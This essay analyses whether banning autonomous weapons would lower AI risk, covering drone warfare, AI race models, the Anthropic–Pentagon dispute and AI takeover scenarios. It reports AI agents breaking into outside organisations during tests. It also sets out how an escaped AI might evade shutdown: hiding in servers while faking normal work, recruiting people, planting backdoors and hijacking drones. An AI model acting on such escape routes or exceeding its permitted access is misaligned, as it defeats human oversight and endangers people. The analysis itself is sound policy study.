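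In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack ended. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had misconfigured. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

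The companies were training and testing their own products. None of these systems was an autonomous weapon and no army was running them, so neither version of the ban would forbid this work.

The incidents fall far short of a catastrophe, since people discovered them and took steps to contain the systems. We also can't infer from them whether civilian laboratories are more careless than military ones. Armies usually keep their failures secret, so we would expect to hear more about accidents at companies even if both had them equally often. The incidents do support the narrower claim that stopping military research would leave an active source of control failures in place.

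### How far civilian drones become weapons

The claim that civilian work would still produce autonomous weapons needs a different kind of evidence, and a reprogrammed car is not the best example. Someone who wants to run people over can already do it by driving, as one man did in Nice in 2016 when he killed 86 people with a lorry. An attacker who reprogrammed a company's whole fleet of cars could do far more damage, but would first have to defeat the company's security. Burri and Robillard make this sound easier than it is when they suggest that one could "just teach" a car to hit pedestrians.

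Ukraine provides a better test. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainians have built very large numbers of armed drones from civilian technology. The most common type is similar to a racing quadcopter, which a pilot flies using video from its camera. It has commercial motors and chips, often runs free software, and typically costs around $500. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones that used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that began as a hobby project.

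Builders turn such a drone into a weapon mainly by adding an explosive charge. They also add better radio links, because each army jams the other's signals. The result is still a remotely piloted weapon, which both versions of the ban would allow.

Adding a small onboard computer brings the drone closer to autonomy, because the computer can recognise an object in the camera's view and keep the drone flying towards it after jamming has cut off the pilot. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. Auterion's founder had earlier created PX4, another free autopilot, as a student in Zurich. So civilian research supplied a large part of the technology.

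With these kits the pilot normally still picks the target, so the drone is not yet an autonomous weapon. But the same sort of computer could probably also run a program that picks targets, though less reliably. Burri and Robillard are therefore right that a ban on military research could not stop people from developing the basic capability. Too many people already know how to build most of it, and they learned from work that no proposed treaty would forbid.

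Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* takes this worry further, warning that near-term technology could give autonomous weapons to small states or to terrorists with "scant expertise or financial resources". Ukraine's experience suggests that a small group could copy one crude drone. But it is weak evidence about whether such a group could build thousands of working drones, because Ukraine has tens of millions of people, skilled engineers, foreign money and a government that buys drones in bulk.

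### What civilian work does not supply

Armed forces at war have data that civilian companies lack. Software that must tell a tank under a camouflage net from a tractor needs many pictures of both, preferably taken from above with a cheap camera in bad weather. Ordinary photo collections contain very few such pictures. In December 2024, Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of battlefield footage, which a civilian company could not have filmed itself. OCHI's founder regarded the footage as training material for AI.

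Testing is a second obstacle, because an enemy keeps changing the conditions. Whitney told DefenseScoop and other reporters that drones and counter-drone systems now evolve in weeks, while defence production usually takes years. A program that finds its targets one month may fail the next, when the other side has new jammers or better camouflage. Hurst said that the Pentagon's group was working inside companies, testing different systems and "giving them live feedback". According to ExecutiveGov, developers will also get more use of the US Army's test ranges. Both measures suggest that civilian testing is not enough.

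Commanders also have to trust the result. In a 2015 HuffPost essay, an AI researcher who had spent four years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described offering to evolve software that would let Mars rovers choose their own routes. The managers refused because nobody could certify a program that no engineer had designed. He expected armies to be just as cautious and thought defence would be the last field to adopt AI. That forecast now looks wrong, since some forces already use autonomous weapons, but the anecdote still illustrates how an organisation can turn down a working technology.

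The largest gap is in production and organisation. The United States has the leading AI companies and by far the largest defence budget, yet its first attempt to field cheap drones in large numbers went poorly. In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme, which was meant to acquire thousands of them. By 2025, according to Defense One (2026), Replicator was struggling without a permanent home or consistent funding, and the Pentagon dissolved it late that year. DroneXL (2026) adds that the programme had struggled to meet its targets and had repeated test failures. Some of these problems were ordinary bureaucratic ones, but a state has to overcome those before it can field anything.

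The replacement plans depend heavily on government action. One programme aims to acquire about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth eventually wants millions of autonomous systems, and he plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command with its own powers to buy and deploy them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drones among the areas where progress depends on steady annual funding increases, and expresses doubt that one-time sums alone will achieve anything. Civilian AI would improve without this government effort, but large arsenals of autonomous weapons probably would not appear.

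Bogosian's own replies to his readers support this point. He argued that automation would not transform armies quickly, noting that German gunsmiths had made revolvers in the 16th century but armies did not widely adopt repeating firearms until the 19th. He added that most industrialised countries still did without automatic loaders for tanks, which had existed for more than half a century. If he is right that armies take decades to adopt existing inventions, the number of autonomous weapons they field will depend on budget and procurement decisions as well as on the existence of civilian AI, and a treaty could change those decisions.

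Burri and Robillard similarly suggest that armies might need their own "sophisticated and discriminate" autonomous weapons to counter the "much cruder" ones that people could make from civilian products. This argument against a ban assumes that military development produces better weapons than converting civilian products does. If that is true, a ban that armies obeyed would change which weapons exist. The change might not be an improvement, since the world might lose a useful defence along with a dangerous arsenal.

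### How much a ban could still change

Supporters of the objection could also reasonably reply that remotely piloted drones would stay legal under either ban. Armies could build them by the million, keep improving their cameras, batteries and explosives, and gather battlefield video for the lawful purpose of training pilots. They would lack only the software that selects targets, which an army might add within weeks in a crisis. How well inspectors could detect such preparations is a problem of verification.

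This reply is especially strong against the narrow ban, because under it an army could openly test and mass-produce autonomous drones that attack vehicles, and most of that work would carry over to weapons that target people. The broad ban would leave an army less prepared, because it could not lawfully test any autonomous attack drone or train units to use one. Untested software can fail badly in its first battle, so a general may not want to rely on it.

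The effect of each ban therefore depends on what civilians would do anyway. They would keep publishing research on computer vision and navigation, so banning military research on the same subjects would hold back rather little knowledge, apart from what depends on military data. But no civilian company has a commercial reason to produce a hundred thousand armed autonomous drones, and none can train an army to use them. The objection is therefore stronger against a ban on research than against a ban on production and possession. A treaty that banned producing and possessing these weapons but allowed all research could prevent more danger than one that banned only military research.

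## Whether military competition makes civilian AI development faster or less safe

Armies do little frontier research, but a ban could still matter if military rivalry changes how companies build AI. For example, a government afraid of losing a war might press a company to hand over a system the company considers unready.

### An arms race and a race to be first

In an arms race, states build weapons because their rivals do. If one country buys 100,000 attack drones, its neighbour may buy 150,000, and this can go on for decades without anybody winning. In a race to be first, competitors try to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) before anyone else. They need not be states, and they hurry because they expect the winner to gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage.

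Haste also creates different dangers in the military and civilian races. Too little testing may lead an army's drone to kill the wrong people and, in the worst case, could let a company's frontier AI system escape human control.

Bogosian had argued that faster AI development would help humanity avoid other dangers. In a 2017 exchange with him, Lee Sharkey replied that this holds only if somebody solves the safety problem, and that people often confuse an AI arms race with a "race to the finish". He thought the worry in an arms race should be that states neglect the safety of much simpler systems, including precautions that protect civilians. Bogosian answered that armies make the same trade-off with weapons that contain no AI, since a demand for firepower leads to accidental damage anyway. He also thought that AI probably wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe, so he was unsure whether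 slower development would be better.

Bogosian's answer about ordinary weapons is reasonable, but it concerns only the arms race. His position on the race to be first depends heavily on his low estimate of the danger from AI. Someone who thinks the danger is high could accept the rest of his argument and still want to slow that race down. A weapons ban would help slow it only if the arms race intensifies the race to be first. That might happen if, for example, a general sees autonomous drones win a battle and decides that the country with the best AI will win every future war.

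### How a race can make teams careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, which reflects how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

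Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5, while its rival has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.3 and 0.4, so the less capable team wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Two more quantities determine how careful the teams are. The first, µ, is the highest capability a team can have, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Precautions can change a score by at most 1, so if µ is 10 the most capable team usually wins however cautious it is, but if µ is 1 it can easily lose by being cautious. The second, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 0 it doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

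Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They plotted the results for two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5. The calculation is simplest for two teams when neither knows its own capability or the other's. With µ and the enmity both set to 1, the teams choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time.

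If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 (in general, by 0.01 divided by µ). Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity, because the rival's AI is just as likely to work but the team values that success less. If both teams start at full safety, the team therefore gains 0.01 from the cut. But it would have won half the time anyway, and a disaster is now 0.01 more likely in those cases, so it loses 0.005 and still comes out ahead.

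The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where another cut would gain 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The winner's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the first cut from full safety would gain only 0.005, which is less than the loss, so both teams remain fully safe. For n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1. With five teams and both µ and enmity at 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

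This equilibrium is also bad for the teams themselves. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), two teams with an enmity of 1 each expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were fully safe, but neither can trust the other to stay fully safe.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table below gives the chance of disaster for two teams when µ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

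| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it can't win otherwise. At an enmity of 1, its safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins, but it has to give up precautions to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 therefore means a 90% chance of disaster, while a team with a large lead can be careful.

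At the lower enmity in the table, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but not when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

These percentages are not forecasts. The disaster risk is high partly because µ is only 1, and nobody knows the real value. The model also has only one winner, and each team chooses its safety level once, knowing exactly how much risk it is taking. A real company can stop after a warning, or misjudge the danger completely.

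Later models qualify the finding about information in *Racing to the Precipice*, which concerns knowledge of capabilities. Teams might also learn how careful their rivals are. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams compete over many rounds, and customers may discover that a team has ignored safety and stop using its products. Suppose the market is worth 4 in each round, precautions cost 1, and a reckless team works one and a half times as fast as a careful one. If customers never find out, the careful team earns 0.6 a round and the reckless one 2.4. If there is a 60% chance that they do, the careful team earns about 2 and the reckless one about 1. Publishing safety failures could therefore make a race safer even if publishing capabilities made it more dangerous.

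Visible danger can also make teams careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which a company advances 1 step in a round if it works safely and 1.5 if it does not. Working unsafely gives a better payoff in every round but adds to the company's own risk of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the equilibria of such a race for companies that are either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe companies can each expect a payoff of 59. An unsafe company with a safe rival can expect 121.6 if it avoids disaster, so it does better than it would by being safe unless its risk of disaster exceeds about 52%. Above about 92%, a company does better to be safe even if its rival is unsafe. Between these levels, the companies may both be safe or both be unsafe, depending on what each expects of the other.

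### What a weapons ban would change in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* includes four factors that a policy might change: the number of teams, the importance of capability, the teams' knowledge of each other and their enmity. Neither version of the ban would close a frontier AI company, so the number of teams would stay about the same. The importance of capability depends mostly on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done about it. Weapons inspectors might learn something about a country's drones, but they would have no reason to measure a frontier laboratory's capability.

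The remaining factor is enmity, or how much each side minds losing the race. A government will mind losing more if it expects the winner to have an army of autonomous weapons that nobody can resist. If a ban made such an army less likely, governments would have less to fear from a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues also thought that building trust between nations could lower enmity. A treaty might help build that trust, but it is unclear whether it would lead states to slow frontier AI.

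The size of this effect is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that fear of autonomous weapons accounts for a twentieth of the enmity, so a ban lowers it from 1 to 0.95. With two teams and µ at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 47% if the teams know nothing about their capabilities, and from 67% to 65% or 66% if they know more. In these cases, the ban removes roughly 1% to 5% of the risk.

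Even this may overstate the effect of a ban, because companies build frontier AI, and their enmity comes mainly from competition for customers, investors and prestige. The fear of losing a war is mainly a government concern, so a ban would reduce the companies' enmity only to the extent that governments influence what they do.

### Secrecy and military control of research

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Riley Simmons-Edler and three colleagues described one way military competition could affect civilian AI development. They expected autonomous weapons to become central to warfare, possibly within five to ten years of 2024, which would make machine learning and robotics critical defence technologies. Governments might then censor publications, divide research into secret compartments, restrict exports and refuse visas to foreign scientists.

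Simmons-Edler and colleagues considered such restrictions futile as well as harmful. The United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen early in the Cold War, and he went on to lead China's rocket programme. Chip controls would not stop autonomous weapons either, because a drone needs far less computing power than a large language model. The V-Bat, a military drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, carries a computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second. The American export limit at the time was 48 times higher. They argued that weapons makers lack good military data, so governments should protect those datasets instead of restricting the whole field.

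Armies could also steer research without making it secret. In China, an estimated 48 universities and 45 enterprises were working on uncrewed undersea vehicles by 2021. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected other countries to draw universities into weapons work, and public money for AI to shift towards topics with military uses. They also expected companies with civilian expertise to come under pressure to take defence contracts.

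Their main concern was for academic freedom and international collaboration, but classifying frontier AI could also raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Outside researchers could no longer test the systems for dangerous behaviour, and safety discoveries in one country might never reach another. But secrecy might also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are more careful when they know less about their rivals. However, a government that hides its progress may lead its rivals to think they are further behind than they are.

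Simmons-Edler and colleagues preferred a full international ban on weapons that make lethal decisions without direct human involvement. They proposed limits instead because the major military powers had already committed themselves to autonomous weapons, which made a complete ban seem increasingly unlikely. They wanted states to agree on acceptable levels of autonomy, keep soldiers on the battlefield alongside the machines, and disclose what their weapons can do. They also wanted universities to scrutinise military funding as they do industry funding, without having to refuse all of it. Their regulation would cover explicit weapons research but not basic AI research, much like the purpose-based rule in the broad ban.

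One of their recommendations may do more than a ban would to curb the race to build the most advanced AI. They urged AI researchers to resist the use of large, general-purpose models in autonomous weapons, and thought armies would find smaller, specialised models easier to adopt anyway. If armies used these smaller models, a country could keep up in drones without having the best frontier AI, so an arms race in drones would give it less reason to join the race for frontier AI.

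### Defence contracts and the dispute over Claude

Several frontier AI companies now work with the military. In 2018, employee protests led Google to cancel a Pentagon contract that could have made drone strikes more accurate, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. In early 2024, OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses of its products. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling.

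The sums are small for such companies. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its agreement with the Pentagon. But by then the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its contracts after a dispute partly about autonomous weapons.

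*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the following facts as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

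In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national security, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

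A Pentagon spokesman said that month that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute over Claude was therefore mainly about whether a supplier or the government should set the limits on its use.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations led to two lawsuits, which had opposite results.

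In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader law, which the majority read as requiring no hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

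The D.C. Circuit accepted that lives could be at risk if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) reports that, as of October, the designation upheld in Washington remained in force, while the California court had permanently blocked the other designation.

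Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader description than the two restrictions the California court described.

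### What the dispute reveals about military pressure

The dispute is good evidence that a military customer can press an AI company to give up safeguards. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggests that competition for contracts adds to the pressure, since a company that sets limits can lose the work to one that does not. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the appeals court its ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all. They were supporting a rehearing and had no direct evidence of what other companies would do, but the incentive they described is plausible. Anthropic estimates that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business.

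The case is weaker evidence that military pressure makes a loss of control more likely. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms. The company had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so removing them would not have changed the model.

The appeals court majority thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude might constrain military operations, so a company that wants defence work may now train its models to refuse fewer requests. That could make a model easier for its operators to control, but also more useful to a general who wanted to seize power.

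A ban would have narrowed this dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and if the United States had accepted the broad ban, those would not have included prohibited autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the Pentagon would still have disagreed about surveillance. The narrow ban would have settled less, because autonomous weapons that attack tanks would have remained lawful. Either ban would have required the United States to join a kind of treaty it opposes.

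A ban would also leave the Pentagon with many other reasons to want frontier AI. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and neither version of the ban would forbid those uses. A government that wants the best AI for finding weaknesses in enemy computers will still worry about a rival getting ahead.

The dispute provides little evidence that military demand sped up AI progress. The Pentagon removed a supplier from its contracts, and investors still gave that supplier far more money than the Pentagon had ever offered.

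### Whether companies would race anyway

Commercial rivalry could probably sustain the race to be first even without military competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. If the danger is low enough, racing at full speed is an equilibrium for both firms, and firms that are equal on safety cannot sustain a joint slowdown. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may either race or hold back together. They are more likely to hold back if safety research advances quickly, the danger is greater or they care more about the distant future. But even very rapid progress on safety does not rule out a race. The model does not include a military, and a weapons ban would change none of these conditions.

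Other policies could reduce the companies' enmity more directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* builds on *Racing to the Precipice* to examine a promise by AI developers to share extraordinary profits. A company that would receive part of its rival's profits has less reason to cut precautions to win.

This reply is a strong objection to the claim that a weapons ban would end the race, but a ban could still make the race slightly less dangerous. Governments can do things that commercial rivals cannot, such as waive safety rules, classify research or order a company to supply its model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, though not carried out, shows that such an order is a realistic possibility. If governments took much more control of frontier AI, their military fears would have more influence on how companies build it, and a ban that reduced those fears would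 be more useful than it would be today.

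## Whether autonomous weapons make a loss of control over AI more dangerous

Even if a ban did nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI, it might make one less harmful, because an escaped AI system would find fewer weapons to use. The argument runs as follows:

1. People will try to correct or switch off an AI system that acts against their wishes.
2. To carry on regardless, the system needs a way to overpower them or make them afraid to try.
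3. Armed machines that obey software give it one, because it can command them without persuading any soldier.
4. So the fewer such machines exist, the fewer means of resistance the system has.

Suppose engineers come to cut off the electricity to a data centre where an AI system is running. If the system has taken control of a thousand armed drones at a nearby base, the engineers may have to turn back. Otherwise, they can probably switch it off.

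The second step has exceptions. A system might copy itself to computers in twenty countries and stay hidden, or become so profitable that nobody with the power to stop it wants to. But the dispute is mostly about the last step, since removing one means of resistance matters little if the system has many others.

### Other ways to overpower people

Bogosian thought in 2017 that a very advanced AI would have plenty of ways to attack, including hacking, social manipulation, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robots it built for itself. He also observed that AI safety researchers rarely propose making the world harder to attack, because they assume that nothing can stop a superintelligent system once it reaches the internet.

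Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the case at greater length in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He asks whether AI systems would win if they attacked humanity, leaving aside why they might attack. Others had already argued that a vastly more intelligent system would win, for instance by inventing weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky thinks systems no cleverer than people could win too, because there could be so many of them.

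His estimate starts from the computing power needed to train the first AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. He assumes training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the system could therefore run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

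These figures are very rough. If running a copy took 100 times as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, there would be 3 million copies. Still, his conclusion does not depend on an exact number. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about them even though they have no bodies on Earth.

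People could try to stop the AI systems by unplugging their servers. Karnofsky expects the systems to prepare for this by acquiring an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can safely run computers and factories. They could recruit people with money, threats or promises and have them rent the buildings. They could also stay on a company's own servers and fake the signs of normal work. From there they might design biological weapons, build robots, or get unsuspecting manufacturers to sell robots with a hidden way in.

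In this account, AI systems don't need autonomous weapons, but the weapons would help them. Karnofsky writes that if AI systems already operated many drones and other military equipment, defending some territory could be "pretty straightforward". The AI systems might also make a deal with a government for protection. The weapons would be most useful after people had noticed the headquarters but before it had become too strong to attack. So even a strong version of the reply doesn't rule out that autonomous weapons would make a loss of control more dangerous.

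### Middling systems and vastly superior ones

A simpler version of the reply holds that weapons people had already built might affect how many die but never who ends up in control. Either people can eventually stop the system, so the loss of control isn't permanent, or they can't, and the system could have obtained weapons for itself.

Whether people can stop an AI system that has escaped their control may depend on whether it can hijack autonomous weapons. A system in a data centre might be unable to build a drone, and certain to be shut down within a day without one. If hijacked drones protect it for six months, it may have time to become much more capable.

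It is more useful to ask how much existing weapons would improve a system's chances at different levels of ability. The percentages below are invented to show the pattern.

| What the system can do | Chance of takeover without existing autonomous weapons | Chance with them |
|---|---|---|
| Break into some company networks, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Break into military networks, but not invent new weapons or run factories alone | 2% | 10% |
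| Far surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion | 90% | 91% |

Taking the weapons away lowers the middling system's chances of success by 8 percentage points, because it is the only one that depends heavily on what people have built. The strongest system barely needs the weapons, so its chances fall by 1 point. The weakest system can't reach the weapons, or can't use them well enough to hold out for long.

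This example may exaggerate the danger from the middling system. The system would still need people to run power stations, repair its computers and make new chips, so killing everyone would also destroy it. It could use the weapons to threaten people or hold territory, but not for long without human help. Small quadcopters can usually fly for less than half an hour, and many attack drones explode when they hit their target, so people would have to charge, arm and replace them.

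An open attack would also expose the system, and even rival governments might then cooperate to shut down the data centres. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait for a chance to act together. A patient system would likewise wait, perhaps until it no longer needed anyone else's weapons. It would have reason to hurry only if waiting were risky, for example if it expected its developers to replace it next month.

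A system's strength also depends on how many copies of it are running. Three hundred million copies of a middling system might together be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the middle one. Karnofsky argues that limiting the number of human-level systems to a few would not reliably prevent this, because one that escaped could hack or rent some of the many other computers in the world and multiply there.

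How much existing weapons matter therefore depends on how long AI systems remain at a middling level. Suppose that during this period the weapons add one percentage point a year to the chance of a takeover. Removing them would then prevent about 5 points of risk if the period lasts five years, but only a quarter of a point if it lasts three months. So people who expect AI to improve very fast should see less value in a weapons ban as a defence against escaped systems. They should also want any ban to come early, because an army can't dismantle a large arsenal in three months.

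Autonomous weapons would still matter somewhat if AI progress were fast. A vastly superior AI system might build its own army within a year, but with an existing one it could win in a week, leaving people less time to react.

### Whether an AI could hijack an army

Bogosian thought an escaped system would have difficulty taking control of an army's weapons, because armies generally protect their equipment better than civilians do and make it harder to reach. He pointed out that fighter jets and power plants also contain electronics. An attacker could already kill many civilians by changing the coordinates in a guided bomb, but such attacks don't happen often. He also thought military work could make other AI safer, since reliability requirements should be strictest for machines built to kill.

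Tests of American weapons are less reassuring. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious security weaknesses in nearly all the developing weapon systems they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. The Pentagon may have improved its security since then, and most of these weapons were not autonomous. But the results suggest that such attacks are rare as much because attackers hold back as because defences are strong. A foreign government that hijacked American bombs would have to fear retaliation, which might not deter an escaped AI.

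Cheap drones may be easier to hack than fighter jets, because a $2,900 drone that needs a new version within weeks is unlikely to get the years of security testing that a $100 million aircraft gets.

A drone that only matches camera images to a list of targets does not reason about its orders, so it cannot resist unlawful ones as Bogosian expects machines to do, though some future weapon might. Today's language models do reason in some sense, but people regularly trick them by hiding instructions in a web page or an email.

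Good security also helps less as the attacker becomes more capable. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic's Dario Amodei claims that a sufficiently powerful AI could compromise "any computer system in the world" (quoted in UIC Law Library, *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*). If he is right, good security would keep a moderately capable AI from taking over the weapons but not a vastly superior one, which fits the pattern in the table.

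The biggest difference between autonomous weapons and a human army is that many machines can share the same software. An attacker may need only one flaw or one false update to turn 100,000 identical drones against their own country, whereas a traitor in a human army of that size would have to win over a great many soldiers, any of whom could report the plot. Hackers whom the United States linked to Russian intelligence did something similar to office computers in 2020, when they hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 organisations installed the update.

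Suppose an army has 100,000 drones, and any program has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker take control. If all the drones run one program, the army has a 5% chance of losing the whole force. If it instead buys 10,000 drones from each of ten suppliers with independent programs, the average loss is still 5,000 drones, but the chance of losing at least half the force falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 16,000. Large losses matter far more to the risk of an AI takeover than the average loss does.

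Real programs are never fully independent. Ten suppliers might all use the same free autopilot or the same chip, and a capable attacker could look for flaws in all ten programs at once. Using several suppliers therefore helps less than the calculation suggests, though it probably still helps a lot against an attacker with limited time.

### What a ban would do about hijacking

A ban on research alone would not remove the drones already in the warehouse. It might make them easier to hijack if it stopped engineers from improving their security. However, the broad ban forbids only research intended to create banned weapons, so repairing an old weapon before destroying it should be lawful. A ban on production and possession would do more, because it would leave fewer weapons to hijack.

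However, both versions of the ban allow remotely piloted drones, which an escaped AI could pilot itself because they obey electronic signals. These drones may even be easier to hijack than autonomous ones, because they have an extra channel for receiving orders.

Autonomous drones would still have one important advantage for an escaped AI, which is that they don't need a continuous link. An army can jam the link that a piloted drone usually depends on, but an autonomous drone that has received a single false order can carry on even while its owners jam every radio frequency. A ban would therefore improve people's chances of stopping a hijacked force, but many weapons that the AI could hijack would remain.

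The narrow ban does even less, since it permits autonomous drones that attack tanks. A hijacker that could rewrite the software might change the target from a tank to a person. The broad ban would remove those drones as well and leave mainly missile defences such as the Phalanx, which stay on their ships and are much less useful for controlling a city.

Limits on deployment would address hijacking more directly than a ban on research. An army could store drones without explosives, require someone to arm each one by hand, and refuse to install updates over the air. It could buy from several suppliers and fit an off switch that the main software can't override. These rules would also cover piloted drones, which a ban on autonomous weapons or on research into them would not. But they slow an army down, so a general who is losing a war may abandon them.

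### When soldiers refuse

An army that obeys software would also help someone who wanted to seize power. Human soldiers can refuse orders, and several rulers have fallen after losing the support of their forces.

In April 2018, uniformed soldiers joined protests against Armenia's prime minister, Serzh Sargsyan, who resigned the same day. A year later, some Sudanese soldiers protected protesters outside the army's headquarters, and the generals removed Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for 30 years. In November 2019, Bolivian police mutinied and the head of the armed forces urged President Evo Morales to resign, which he did.

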